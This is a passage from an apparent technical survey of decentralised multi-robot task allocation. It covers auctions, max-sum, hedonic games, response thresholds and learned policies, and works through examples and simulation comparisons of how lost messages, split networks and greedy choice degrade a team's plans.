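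Zhang, Collins and Barbu (2013) found a similar limit in another method that moves tasks between robots. The distributed version kept improving its plan but settled on a worse one than the central version did. For problems with one task per robot, swapping can reach the optimum if it includes longer chains. Liu and Shell, in *A Distributable and Computation-flexible Assignment Algorithm*, present a method that starts from any valid assignment and improves it step by step until it is the best possible. The assignment is valid at every step, so a team that runs out of time can use the current one.

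### Passing on the value of each choice

Trading changes a plan that already exists. Max-sum instead has neighbours work out together which combination of choices is best. It solves distributed constraint optimisation problems, in which each robot controls one choice and the team's score is a sum of parts that each involve only a few robots. A robot sends each neighbour a short table. For every option the neighbour has, the table shows the highest score that the sender, and the robots beyond it, could still achieve. Robot i's message to robot k is

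mᵢ→ₖ(xₖ) = max over xᵢ of [sᵢ(xᵢ) + cᵢₖ(xᵢ, xₖ) + Σ mₗ→ᵢ(xᵢ)].

Here xᵢ is robot i's choice and sᵢ is its own score for that choice. The term cᵢₖ is zero if the two choices are compatible and minus infinity if they clash. The sum covers the messages i has received from its other neighbours.

Suppose in the running example A can do only task 1 or 2, B only task 1 or 3, and C either does task 3 or stays idle. A's message to B contains 9 for the case where B takes task 1, because A must then take task 2, and 10 for the case where B takes task 3. C's message to B contains 5 for the first case, where C can do task 3, and 0 for the second, where C must stay idle. B adds its own scores to these numbers. Task 1 would give the team 9 + 9 + 5 = 23 points and task 3 would give it 3 + 10 + 0 = 13, so B chooses task 1. The messages B sends to A and C lead A to choose task 2 and C to choose task 3.

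The result is exact if the links between conflicting choices form no loop. If A and C could both do task 2, the three robots would form a loop. A number that B sent to A could then come back to B through C, and B would count it twice. On networks with loops, max-sum often finds good plans, but it may find a poor one or never settle on one. It also needs much more computation when one part of the score depends on many robots at once. With five robots and ten options each, it must compare 100,000 combinations, unless the score has a simple form that allows a shortcut.

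### Joining the group that pays best

Some tasks can use several robots, so the team has to decide how many go to each. *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System* (2017) treats this as a game in which each agent joins the group it prefers. The method, known as GRAPE, is anonymous because an agent's preference depends on the size of a group, not on who is in it. Each agent keeps its own record of who is in which group, along with a count of how often the record has changed and a time stamp.

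For example, three robots might all be assigned to task X, which is worth 12 points, while task Y is worth 6. The robots at a task share its points equally, so each gets 4. Any one of them would get 6 by moving to Y, but if all three moved, each would get only 2. In GRAPE, each robot enters its own move in its record, raises the record's count to 1, adds a time stamp and sends the record to its neighbours. A robot adopts a record it receives if that record has a higher count than its own, or the same count and a higher time stamp. All three robots end up with the same record, in which only one has moved. The two still at X now get 6 each, so neither would gain by moving to Y.

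If agents never prefer a larger group to a smaller one at the same task, the game always reaches a point where no agent gains by switching tasks alone, and the number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the team. The resulting plan may not be the best, since reaching a better one may require two agents to switch together. The condition also rules out joint tasks such as lifting a beam. Every message has to contain the whole team's record, and when several agents switch at the same time, only one of the competing records survives.

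### Acting with little or no agreement

Swarms of simple robots can divide work without exchanging any messages. In a response-threshold method, which biologists developed to explain how social insects share out work, each robot senses how urgently a task needs doing. It starts the task with probability

P = s² / (s² + θ²),

where s is the strength of the signal and θ is the robot's own threshold. With a threshold of 10, a robot responds to a signal of 5 with probability 20 per cent and to a signal of 20 with probability 80 per cent. Neglected tasks send stronger signals and attract more robots. Robots with low thresholds for a task start it early and so become its specialists.

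This works well when a task needs only an approximate number of robots, as in gathering food or clearing rubble, but badly when each task needs exactly one. If ten robots each respond with probability 10 per cent, exactly one goes in 39 per cent of cases, none in 35 per cent, and two or more in 26 per cent. The robots also have to be close enough to sense the signal.

A team can also agree on rules for allocating tasks before it sets off. *Development of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms for Multi-Agent Systems* presents two "playbook" algorithms for links on which far fewer than one message in a hundred gets through. One is based on dividing up the area and the other on the travelling salesman problem, which means finding the shortest tour of a set of places. Rules like these need few or no messages, but they can't take account of events their designers didn't foresee.

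### Learning the rules in advance

Designers can train a neural network to produce the rules instead of writing them by hand. During training, usually in simulation, the learning algorithm can use information about the whole team. It can reward choices that help the team, or train the network to imitate a central planner. Afterwards each robot runs its own copy of the network, using only what it senses and what its neighbours send, so the team doesn't depend on a central view during a mission.

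*MAST* (2025) uses a transformer, a type of neural network that learns how much weight to give each piece of information, to process what agents observe and share. In one test, agents with only local information had to divide a set of goals among themselves and travel to them. MAST had a success rate of about 85 per cent and did better than DHBA. This was a demanding comparison because DHBA had been the best decentralised method in an earlier study when it had information from a large enough neighbourhood, and because the version tested here ignored communication delays, which the experiments with MAST included.

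Other learned methods still include some explicit bargaining. Nguyen and colleagues describe one in which an agent that needs help messages its neighbours, and idle agents offer to take part. If too few offer, the agent can pass the unfilled part of the task to a mediator, usually a neighbour with many contacts, which looks for helpers further away. The agents learn by trial and error whom to involve and how to prepare for new tasks.

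There is usually no proof that a learned policy alone will keep two robots from choosing the same goal. The policy may also do worse when the team, the terrain or the radio links differ from those in training. Robots that approach the same goal can compare bids to reduce the risk of duplicated work, but they need a working link at that moment.

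## What do lost messages and split networks do to a decentralised team?

When messages go missing, the robots in a decentralised team stop agreeing on who is doing what. A robot that misses a teammate's claim may do the same task again, and one that misses a withdrawal may leave a task to a teammate that has already given it up.

In the running example, suppose the link between B and C fails before the auction starts. A and B still exchange tables, but C is cut off from both. A outbids B for task 1 with a bid of 10. B then takes task 2 with a bid of 4, because C's bid of 6 never reaches it. C also takes task 2, so two robots do that task and nobody does task 3. If task 2 counts once, at C's higher score, the team earns 10 + 6 = 16 points.

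A planner on A would also lose contact with C, and C would stay idle. But the planner would still find the best plan for A and B, with A on task 2 and B on task 1. That plan would score 18 points, more than the decentralised team scores with all three robots working.

If the link returns before the robots reach their tasks, the auction recovers. B learns of C's bid, gives up task 2 and takes task 3, which brings the total to 19, the same as if nothing had failed. The planner also recovers by sending C to task 3, which brings its total to the full 23.

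The comparison changes with the link that fails and the robot that does the planning:

| Links lost | Auction | Planner on A | Planner on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 23 | 23 |
| B–C | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| A–B | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| Both | 16 | 10 | 9 |

The auction loses at most 3 points, while the planner can lose 14, but the auction starts from a worse plan. An MIT thesis, *Decentralized task allocation in communication contested environments* (2016), also identifies settings that don't benefit from decentralisation.

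The damage also depends on how long the robots act on wrong information. *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on supervising robot fleets, notes that lost packets and delays mainly slow the flow of information and cause temporary inconsistencies. The robots correct these once communication resumes, provided the network reconnects often enough. While it is disconnected, the separated groups can't coordinate with each other.

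### Three models of loss

Most experiments on unreliable links use one of three models. In the Bernoulli model, described earlier, each message is lost independently with probability p, so n copies all fail with probability pⁿ.

The Gilbert–Elliott model produces bursts of message loss by switching each link between a good state and a bad one. If a link in the bad state stays there with probability b from one message to the next, an outage lasts 1/(1 − b) messages on average. With the settings that Lott and Honary use, outages last about 6 messages and good spells last 25 when the average loss is 20 per cent. At 50 per cent, both last about 10 messages.

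The Rayleigh fading model makes loss depend on distance. A signal weakens as it travels, and it also reaches the receiver by several paths whose waves may reinforce or cancel one another. With Lott and Honary's settings, a message sent over a distance d arrives with probability

exp(−k d³),

where k is larger for a less sensitive receiver. At the sixth of their eight levels of severity, 88 per cent of messages cross 6 metres, 35 per cent cross 12 metres and 3 per cent cross 18. Their four robots start 6 metres apart in a line, so neighbours hear each other well and the two at the ends hardly at all. Robots close together are also the likeliest to want the same task, so this kind of loss should do less harm than its average suggests.

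None of these models permanently splits a team in two. The harshest fading comes close, since only about one message in 14,000 crosses 12 metres, but the robots may soon move closer together. Experiments with these models are therefore better evidence about poor links than about long splits.

### Six methods on the same missions

The largest comparison so far is Lott and Honary's, published in September 2026. They tested CBAA, ACBBA, PI, HIPC, DMCHBA and DGA on 500 random layouts of ten places. They ran each method on every layout under 25 communication conditions: perfect links, and eight severity levels for each loss model. HIPC, PI and DGA were run twice, with different settings for MinMax and MinSum, for a total of 112,500 simulations.

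The table gives averages over the 24 conditions with imperfect links. A step is a move of one square. The last column gives the number of messages per step taken by the team, under the MinMax settings.

| Method | Longest route (MinMax) | Total travel (MinSum) | Messages per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGA | 24.5 | 67.2 | 3.4 |
| DMCHBA | 24.8 | 90.0 | 2.1 |
| HIPC | 25.1 | 67.0 | 2.6 |
| CBAA | 26.0 | 96.4 | 5.2 |
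| ACBBA | 26.9 | 95.7 | 3.7 |
| PI | 29.1 | 105.9 | 2.5 |

The finishing times were close. DGA kept the longest route of any robot shorter than the other methods did in 18 of the 24 conditions, but its average lead over DMCHBA was 0.29 steps, or about half a second of driving. CBAA, which commits each robot to only one place at a time, finished 6 per cent behind DGA.

Lost messages also delayed finishing less than one might expect. When 40 per cent of messages were lost independently of one another, DGA's longest route grew by 11 per cent, from 21.9 steps to 24.4. Total travel increased more. DGA's rose by 25 per cent, from 53.8 steps with perfect links to an average of 67.2 with imperfect ones. PI's rose by 69 per cent, from 62.5 to 105.9, and PI fell from third place to last.

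Repeat visits help explain the difference. With the MinSum settings and imperfect links, PI's robots made 3.4 visits per mission to places that a teammate had already reached, compared with 1.3 for HIPC and 1.2 for DGA. Each repeat visit adds to the total travel, but it adds to the longest route only if the busiest robot makes it. With the MinMax settings, DGA and HIPC each averaged 1.4 repeat visits and DMCHBA 1.7, yet DMCHBA's longest route was shorter than HIPC's because it shared the work more evenly.

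DMCHBA sent the fewest messages because its robots work out the assignment from ordinary position reports instead of exchanging bids or plans. The message counts don't account for length, though, so a single bid counts the same as a set of changed routes.

In further tests on grids from 14 to 34 squares wide, DGA and DMCHBA still did best on the longest route, and DGA and HIPC on total travel. Lott and Honary left comparison with a central planner to future work, so their results are no evidence that any of these decentralised methods beats one on bad links. The simulations also exempted collision warnings from loss, although a real radio that drops bids would drop some of those warnings too.

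### Agreeing before anyone moves

A moving team can correct mistakes as it goes. Lott and Honary also tested whether the robots could settle on a complete plan while standing still. They left out CBAA because it doesn't make such plans. A plan was complete if every place appeared in exactly one robot's route, and stable if it stayed the same for three checks in a row and then for ten more rounds. The robots had 500 rounds to reach a complete, stable plan.

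These are the results with ten places when half of all messages disappeared independently:

| Method | Reached a complete plan | Kept it |
|---|---|---|
| HIPC | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| DMCHBA | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| ACBBA | 35 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| DGA | 5 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| PI | 18 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

DMCHBA sent no allocation messages in this test, so its perfect score doesn't show that it copes with lost messages. Instead, each robot ran the same calculation on the same list of places and starting positions. Once the robots are moving, their reports can get lost, which is why DMCHBA made 1.7 repeat visits per mission.

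HIPC did exchange messages, so its score is more informative. But it probably also benefited from the shared starting data, which let each robot predict its teammates correctly before hearing from them. A test in which the robots began with different maps or battery readings would be harder for both methods.

ACBBA and PI often found a complete plan and then moved away from it. Lott and Honary's ACBBA sends only changed entries, so a robot that misses an update may hold an outdated entry until something else changes. At 50 per cent loss, a single broadcast reaches all three teammates only one time in eight. A version that regularly sent the whole table might have done much better.

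DGA failed at an earlier stage. A robot could adopt a teammate's plan only after receiving every fragment of it. A plan split into five fragments, each sent once, would arrive whole 3 per cent of the time. Larger problems need more data, and at 25 per cent loss DGA never reached a complete plan for 25 or 50 places.

DGA kept a plan in only 4 of 100 static trials with 50 per cent message loss. In the moving missions, where its robots could revise their plans on the way, it performed best in most of the conditions with impaired communication. A team may not need full agreement before it starts if it can tolerate a few repeat visits, but it does need that agreement or some other safeguard if its robots must not meet at the same place.

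### How much computing each method needs

With ten places and perfect links, the team's total computing time for allocation during a mission was 0.014 seconds with CBAA, 0.025 with DMCHBA, 0.030 with ACBBA and 9.6 with DGA. Split among four robots, DGA's total is 2.4 seconds each, in a mission with about 35 seconds of driving. Lott and Honary's simulated robots didn't have to wait for the computing to finish. If they had to stop to compute, DGA would lose its narrow lead over DMCHBA, though robots that can plan while driving would keep more of it. The times come from Python programs on a laptop, and faster code would reduce them.

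With 50 places, the costs depended heavily on when the planning took place:

| Method | Agreeing on a full plan first | During a mission |
|---|---|---|
| CBAA | Not tested | 0.09 s |
| ACBBA | 310 s | 0.26 s |
| PI | 61 s | 0.40 s |
| DMCHBA | 0.15 s | 0.96 s |
| HIPC | 2.9 s | 1.0 s |
| DGA | 16 s | 37 s |

ACBBA was the slowest method for planning in advance but the fastest multi-task method during a mission. In advance, its robots had to consider routes through all 50 places and keep planning until the plan stopped changing. During the mission, each robot planned only two places ahead. A designer who timed only the advance planning would therefore choose badly for a team that replans during the mission.

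### Long plans go out of date

How far ahead a robot should plan also depends on how reliable its communication links are. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, varied the maximum number of places in each robot's bundle from 1 to 12. They tested ACBBA, PI and HIPC on 300 layouts of ten places, with perfect links and with 25 per cent independent message loss.

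With perfect links, longer bundles cut total travel but lengthened the longest route. Increasing the bundle length from 1 to 12 reduced ACBBA's total travel by 19 per cent and increased its longest route by 46 per cent. For PI the figures were 23 and 94 per cent, and for HIPC 32 and 68 per cent. A robot with room for many places in its bundle can claim a whole cluster, which saves travel but leaves its teammates with little to do.

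When messages were lost, long bundles no longer gave ACBBA and PI an advantage, and the bundle limit that minimised total travel fell from 12 to 2. Keeping the limit at 12 increased total travel by 14 per cent with ACBBA and 7 per cent with PI, compared with a limit of 2. It also made the longest route 30 per cent longer with ACBBA and 42 per cent longer with PI.

Lott and Honary suggest that when bundles are long, each lost message leaves more outdated commitments. HIPC still did best with long bundles, perhaps because its robots predict much of the plan instead of waiting to receive it. The same pattern appeared with 5 and 20 places, though each was tested in only 25 layouts. They did not test bursts of lost messages, which could change the best limit on bundle length again.

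These results also make PI's last place in the larger comparison less conclusive. In that comparison, Lott and Honary required ACBBA, PI and HIPC to plan at least two places ahead so that all three remained multi-task methods. With perfect links, limiting PI to one place would have shortened its longest route by about a tenth.

### Why earlier comparisons ranked the methods differently

Nayak and colleagues compared CBAA, ACBBA, DHBA, HIPC and PI under the same three kinds of loss, with 50 random layouts per condition. When the robots knew all the places in advance and the links were good, the robot with the longest route generally travelled the shortest distance under ACBBA, although PI sent fewer messages than ACBBA in the bursty model. In Lott and Honary's results, ACBBA comes fifth out of six.

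Lott and Honary attribute the difference to their wider range of methods and a different way of running the missions. The wider range explains why DGA and DMCHBA now lead, since neither was in the earlier comparison. It doesn't explain why ACBBA also fell behind HIPC and CBAA, which were both in that comparison.

The way the robots sent messages may explain part of this. In Nayak and colleagues' tests, each robot ran its algorithm and broadcast its list of winning bids every tenth of a second, so if one list was lost, another soon followed. At 50 per cent independent loss, the chance of missing ten in a row is about one in a thousand. Lott and Honary's ACBBA does not repeat its messages steadily in this way.

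The bids also differed. In the earlier study, a robot's cost included the distance it had already travelled, so a robot that had done a lot of work was less likely to win more. This spread the work out, as MinMax requires. Lott and Honary's bids count only the travel that a place would add. That difference would also explain why a limit of 25 places per bundle suited ACBBA in the earlier tests, even though long bundles greatly lengthened the longest route in the later ones.

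Nayak and colleagues ran a second set of missions in which the robots first had to find the places. When links were poor, CBAA was generally better, though robots using HIPC sometimes travelled less. Under CBAA a robot holds one task at a time, so it has little to revise when the list changes, and its teammates have few claims to miss.

Cao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms Considering Non-Ideal Communication Factors*, tested CBAA, CBBA, HIPC, PI, DHBA and DGA with lost packets, delays and bit errors, and reached another different ranking. CBBA was the most reliable and efficient method for planning before departure and produced the best plans during missions. DHBA was more reliable and sent less data under harsh conditions. Lott and Honary report that DGA also had the best conflict-free longest routes in this comparison.

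The two rankings conflict less than they seem to, partly because Cao and colleagues tested standard CBBA for planning before departure, with all robots exchanging information synchronously, whereas Lott and Honary tested ACBBA. DGA can also produce the shortest routes when it reaches a plan but be less reliable at reaching one.

Bit errors caused conflicting allocations. The other studies could not show this effect because their messages either arrived intact or not at all. Suppose robot A bids 10 (1010 in binary) for task 1, and the first digit is flipped before the bid reaches robot B. B reads 0010, or 2, and keeps the task with its own bid of 9. Both robots now hold task 1 until an undamaged message arrives. Most radios use a checksum to detect such errors and discard the damaged message, so B would receive no bid instead of a wrong one.

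ACBBA has performed poorly in more detailed network models. Rantanen, Modares and colleagues (2018), in *Performance of the asynchronous consensus based bundle algorithm in lossy network environments*, ran it in an emulator built for drone networks. Some tasks went to several drones and others to none, especially as the numbers of drones and tasks grew. Rantanen, Mastronarde and colleagues (2019), in *Decentralized Task Allocation in Lossy Networks*, again found redundant assignments under realistic conditions. Bapat and colleagues cite evidence from this research that duplicate assignments can make ACBBA very inefficient even when communication is nearly perfect.

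Leaving a task without a robot is usually more serious than assigning it to two. A duplicate wastes a trip, but if every robot treats the task as a teammate's, no robot goes. Lott and Honary's robots eventually avoid this because each keeps a place on its list until it gets there or is told that another robot has.

A method's rank on a perfect network doesn't reliably predict its rank on a bad one, which was also true of the single-auctioneer auctions in *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments*. For decentralised methods, the rank also depends on how often the robots repeat their messages and what their bids include.

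### A longer range can make the plan worse

More communication usually helps, but not always. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *Target assignment for robots constrained by limited communication range*, give an example with four robots and five places in an area 100 metres square. Each robot starts with a planned tour of all five. Robots that come into contact divide the places among themselves, and a robot stops when it knows that all its places have been visited.

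With a range of 25 metres, only robots 1 and 2 are in contact at the start. They divide the places between them, while robots 3 and 4 set off on their full tours. Robot 3 visits place 3 and then heads for place 2, as robot 2 is also doing. When the two come into range, robot 3 is closer to place 2, so robot 2 leaves it to robot 3 and stops after 24 seconds. The four robots travel for 57, 24, 36 and 57 seconds, or 174 in total.

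When the communication range is 30 metres, robot 3 joins the other two from the start. The three divide up all five places without allowing for robot 4, which is still out of range. They send robot 3 to place 4, but robot 4 is closer, so robot 3 travels for 34 seconds for nothing. Robot 2 now has to visit both place 2 and place 3, which takes 56 seconds. The total rises to 180.

The larger group's plan was better for the robots it knew about but worse for the whole team. Under MinMax, though, the longer range did slightly better, with a longest trip of 56 seconds instead of 57.

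In simulations with 500 random layouts, a longer range generally helped this method. But with six robots and 30 places, the average result got worse when the range grew from 400 to 500 metres. Results were even more erratic under a simpler rule, where each robot heads for the nearest place and communicates with others only when they choose the same one.

One response is for robots to pool their information first. In *Distributed Task Assignment for Multiple Robots Under Limited Communication Range*, they do this by running a consensus procedure before the task auction. This removes disagreements within a connected group, but the group still has no information about what an unreachable robot is doing.

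### Working with almost no messages

When fewer than one message in a hundred gets through, methods that rely on bargaining can fail completely. Bapat and colleagues describe robots that start close together and can't receive each other's messages. Because the robots calculate similar costs, they all choose the same places in the same order, and the team does no better than a single robot.

Their playbook algorithms avoid this by dividing the work according to a rule that every robot can apply alone. Each robot must know all the places, the number of robots in the team and its own identity number. It doesn't need to know where the others are.

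The Spatial Division Playbook sorts the places by their direction from the centre of the map and cuts the map into wedges with nearly the same number of places in each. The robots take wedges in order of robot number. The Travelling Salesman Playbook calculates one tour through all the places, at most 50% longer than the shortest possible, and cuts it into pieces of nearly equal length. All the robots calculate the same tour and cuts, so no two start with the same piece.

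When a robot finishes its own piece of the work, it moves on to the next robot's piece, and so on round the team. It skips a place only if it has heard that another robot has been there, so the rare messages that arrive only save unnecessary trips. The team therefore completes every task even if all but one of the robots are lost, provided the survivor has enough fuel.

Because the rule ignores starting positions, a robot may have to cross the whole map to reach its first place. That trip can be no longer than the map's diagonal, while the length of the tour grows roughly with the square root of the number of places. With 60 places instead of 15, the tour is about twice as long, but the maximum length of the first trip is the same. The rule therefore suits missions with many places.

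Bapat and colleagues tested both playbooks against ACBBA, DHBA, PI and a genetic algorithm in 21,600 simulations with five robots and 10 to 60 places. The playbooks tended to finish first when communication was very poor and there were more than 30 places. The tour-based playbook beat the slice-based one except when there were ten places.

The playbooks seldom won on another measure, the time until at least one robot knows that the mission is complete. A robot that hears nothing has to check its teammates' places itself. This measure may matter more than the time of the last visit to a commander waiting for confirmation that every house has been searched. The playbooks also gain little from better links, because they include no replanning around the robots' actual positions.

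### Repeating messages, keeping relays and planning meetings

The simplest remedy for random loss is to repeat messages, as standard CBBA does every round. But when losses come in Lott and Honary's bursts and average 50 per cent, ten consecutive copies are all lost 19 per cent of the time, so the copies need to be further apart.

Repeating messages uses up bandwidth, and several newer methods send fewer of them instead. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) presents a version of CBBA that reduces the load on the network by trying to choose the best moments to communicate. On a bad link, a robot that sends messages only when it has new information should also repeat its latest table from time to time, since other robots may otherwise never receive what was in a lost message.

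Neither approach gets a message across a split. A robot has to move to do that, and the team can allocate the move like any other task. A robot can act as a relay by standing between others and passing on their messages. If each robot has a range of 250 metres, connecting one to a base one kilometre away takes three relays.

*Swarm Relays* (2019) uses CBAA, an auction without an auctioneer, to fill the positions in such a chain. Each position is a task, and robots bid on it according to how far they would have to travel. Only robots not already in a chain can bid. Because the team needs a network to run the auction that maintains it, it has to hold the auction while the free robots can still reach one another.

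*Fast and scalable multi-robot deployment planning under connectivity constraints* (2025) calculates where relays should stand so that explorers can communicate with a base station from their goals. The robots may lose contact while they travel between positions. The paper contrasts this with permanent connection, which restricts every movement and is common in urgent disaster missions.

A robot acting as a relay does no other work. In the running example, if B had to stand still to keep A and C connected, the team could score at most 16 points, with A on task 1 and C on task 2. This is the same score the auction produced with the link cut. A relay makes more sense when it serves several robots, or when a conflict would be dangerous.

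A team can instead let its robots lose contact between arranged meetings. *CoCoPlan* (2026), which schedules tasks and communication together, describes a trade-off between constant contact, which makes the robots less efficient at their tasks, and meetings in pairs, which spread news slowly. In *BodyGuards* (2026), the robots form a ring, and each meets only its two neighbours at agreed places and times. In a ring of ten, news takes five meetings to reach the robot on the opposite side. A robot with time to spare before a meeting can explore instead of waiting.

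The robots have to choose their next meeting place before they know where their work will take them. In exploration, they usually choose the middle of the current frontiers or a random frontier. According to *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (2026), these tend to be poor places by the time the robots meet, because the frontiers have moved.

In *Energy-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Persistent Tasks* (2021), a robot that loses contact without having arranged a meeting finishes its current task, then heads for the last known position of its nearest teammate. This assumes that the teammate is still within range of that spot. A teammate flying away at 10 metres a second would leave a 250-metre range in 25 seconds, so the rule works best for short tasks and slow robots.

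Bai and colleagues measured when a meeting is worth the detour. In one method, all the robots first head for the middle of the places until the whole team is connected, and then one robot plans for everyone. This gave good results at every communication range, with little variation. But robots that divided the work whenever they happened to meet did better once the range reached about half of what would almost certainly connect the team from the start. In one case with six robots, 30 places and a range of 300 metres, they travelled for a total of 2,973 seconds, compared with 3,855 for the team that met first.

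## How much worse are decentralised plans than central ones?

A decentralised plan can fall short of the best central plan because robots choose greedily, lack information or disagree. Robots choose greedily when they take the highest score available, even if that leaves their teammates worse off. They disagree when each follows part of a different plan.

In the running example, the auction scores 19 points and the best plan scores 23. The whole difference comes from greedy choice, because the robots finish with identical tables and the central greedy procedure that CBBA matches also scores 19.

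Missing information can make a plan worse even when the planner isn't greedy. When the link between B and C fails, a planner on A finds the best plan for A and B but scores only 18, because it can't communicate with C. Disagreement can also lower the score, even when every robot has all the facts, because two robots following different but equally good plans may go to the same task.

Only disagreement requires more than one decision-maker. A central planner can also choose greedily. Ride-hailing and meal-delivery companies allocate work centrally, but Lujak, Giordani and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation*, note that these companies conventionally don't reassign a driver who has been matched, even if a more efficient match exists.

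### Greedy choice earns at least half

If each robot does one task and no score is negative, a greedy plan always earns at least half of the best possible total. Each time the greedy procedure gives a task to a robot, it blocks every remaining pair that includes that robot or that task. The best plan contains at most one pair with that robot and one with that task, so each pick blocks at most two pairs from the best plan. Neither is worth more than the pick, because both were available when the procedure chose the highest-scoring pair. The procedure continues until it has blocked every pair with a positive score, so the best plan is worth at most twice the greedy one.

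In the running example, the first pick is A with task 1, worth 10. It blocks two pairs in the best plan, A2 and B1, worth 9 each. The second pick, C with task 2, is worth 6 and blocks C3, worth 5. The last pick, B with task 3, blocks no more pairs from the best plan.

No better guarantee is possible, because greedy plans can come as close to half as one likes. Suppose the scores are these:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
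|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 10.01 | 10 |
| Robot B | 10 | 0 |

The greedy procedure gives task 1 to A, which leaves B with a worthless task, and the team earns 10.01 points. The opposite assignment earns 20.

The proof depends on taking the highest score first. Suppose instead that the robots take turns in a fixed order, each choosing its best free task. If A scores 1 on task 1, B scores 100 on it and neither can do anything else, the team earns 1 point instead of the possible 100 when A goes first. In the running example, the team earns 17, 19 or 23 points depending on the order, with 23 if the order is B, A, C.

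Taking turns is safe if an agent may choose a task that another has already chosen and count whatever value it adds. In the last example, B could then join A at task 1 and add 99 points. *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information* (Gharesifard and Smith, 2017) proves that agents choosing this way also reach at least half of the best total if choices have diminishing returns, an extra choice never lowers the total, and each agent knows all the choices made before its own.

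In outline, the argument adds the best plan's choices to the greedy ones, one agent at a time. The combined total is at least as high as the best plan's, because extra choices never lower it. Each added choice contributes no more than it would have on that agent's turn, when the agent picked something at least as good. Together, the additions are therefore worth no more than the greedy total, so the best plan is worth at most twice the greedy total. The same reasoning covers bundles built by taking the highest marginal score first, as long as no robot fills its bundle.

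*Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), a survey of this branch of mathematics, stresses the importance of the condition that extra choices never lower the total. Travel costs can violate it, and they can also make tasks help each other. Suppose again that each place is worth 21 points and each metre of travel subtracts 2, but the two places are 12 and 13 metres from the only robot. Visiting just one would lose 3 or 5 points, so a greedy robot stays where it is and scores 0. Visiting both in one 13-metre trip would earn 42 − 26 = 16. Greedy planning therefore can't guarantee any fixed percentage of the best score when travel costs are subtracted.

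Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to the score, not to the distance travelled. Suppose ten places are worth 100 points each, every metre travelled subtracts one point, and the best plan visits all ten in 50 metres, scoring 950. A plan that visits all ten but scores half as much would take 525 metres, more than ten times the distance.

### Exact plans without a centre

When each robot does one task, a decentralised team can find the best plan, rather than just a greedy one, provided the network stays connected for long enough.

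Robots can divide tasks among themselves by putting prices on them, as in an auction algorithm that Dimitri Bertsekas devised in 1979. Each robot without a task picks the task worth the most points to it after subtracting the current price. It then raises that price by the difference in net points between its best and second-best options, plus a small fixed step. If another robot held the task, that robot has to bid again.

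With a step of 0.25, the running example needs four bids:

| Bidder | Points left after paying for tasks 1, 2 and 3 | Task taken | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| B | 7.75, 4, 3 | 1, from A | 5.25 |
| A | 4.75, 9, 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| C | −0.25, 1.5, 5 | 3 | 3.75 |

This is the 23-point plan. In the earlier auction, A kept task 1 because its bid cost it nothing. Here B's bid raises the price of task 1 so much that A prefers task 2. At the end, each robot is within one step of its best option at the current prices, so the plan is within 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 points of the best. All scores are whole numbers, so this plan must be the best.

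A larger step settles the prices faster but less precisely. A common remedy is to start with a large step and shrink it, keeping the prices each time. *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (2023) gives the worst-case computing time of such a version as proportional to nm log(nC), where n is the number of robots, m is the number of allowed robot–task pairs and C is the range of the scores. The algorithm still works when the robots run it themselves without a common clock.

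Prices, like bids, have to travel through the network. For one peer-to-peer version with a fixed step ε, the worst-case number of rounds grows in proportion to Δn³(c_max − c_min)/ε, where Δ is the network diameter and c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest scores. Halving ε therefore doubles the worst-case number of rounds.

*A Distributed Version of the Hungarian Method for Multi-Robot Assignment* (Chopra, Notarstefano and colleagues, 2018) avoids the step. Each robot keeps a set of prices, a short list of promising robot–task pairs and a counter that shows how far the calculation has got. In every round, it sends all of this to its neighbours and adopts the most advanced version it receives. If the calculation needs a pair from that robot, the robot adds its best one. Once a robot has all the pairs needed for the next step of the Hungarian method, it carries out the step, raises the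 counter and sends the new version to its neighbours.

All the robots end up with the same best plan, even when several plans tie for best. With r robots, the method needs at most about r² steps, and news of each step can take up to r − 1 rounds to cross the network, so the number of rounds grows at worst with the cube of r. In simulations the method usually finished much sooner.

Each message lists at most 2r − 1 pairs. For 100 robots that is 199 pairs, compared with 10,000 scores in the full table. But if the radios can send the whole table, the robots can share it in at most 99 rounds and each solve the problem alone, as in DHBA. The distributed Hungarian method is therefore useful mainly where messages must be short. Chopra and colleagues wanted every robot to follow the same routine, and weren't trying to beat existing methods on speed or message load. Another distributed Hungarian method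 relies on certain robots to start the searches and synchronise the rest, and the number of messages it needs grows with n³.

A team that accepts a slightly worse plan can, in theory, finish in far fewer rounds. With high probability, the method in *Scalable Auction Algorithms for Bipartite Maximum Matching Problems* (2023) gets within a fraction 7ε of the best total in a number of rounds proportional to log³(W) log(n)/ε⁴, where W measures the spread of the scores. Message length grows only with log n. But guaranteeing 90 per cent of the best total requires an ε of 1/70, which makes 1/ε⁴ about 24 million. The method also assumes a shared blackboard that every participant can read, which a chain of short-range radios doesn't provide.

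None of these methods extends to routes, where the pairs have no fixed scores.

### Choosing without knowing what others chose

The guarantee of one half assumes that each agent knows every earlier choice. Gharesifard and Smith also worked out how much of this guarantee remains when agents know only some of them. In their model, an information link runs from one agent to a later one if the later agent can take the first agent's choice into account. Two agents can have an information link without a direct radio link, because relays in a connected network can deliver every choice if the agents wait. An information link is missing when the later agent chose before news of the earlier choice arrived, or while the network was split.

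With no links at all, n agents are sure of only 1/n of the best total. Ten drones may all pick the same house, because it is the best choice for each of them separately. With some links, the guaranteed share is at least

1/(n − ω + 2),

where ω is the size of the largest group in which every pair has a link. There are also problems in which the agents may get no more than χ/n, where χ is the smallest number of colours that lets every agent have a different colour from those it has links with.

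Suppose ten agents form two groups of five, with full information inside each group and none between them. Both ω and χ are 5, so the guaranteed share is between 1/7 and 1/2. For separate groups like these, Gharesifard and Smith also prove a better lower limit of 1/(2κ), where κ is the number of groups, which is 1/4 here.

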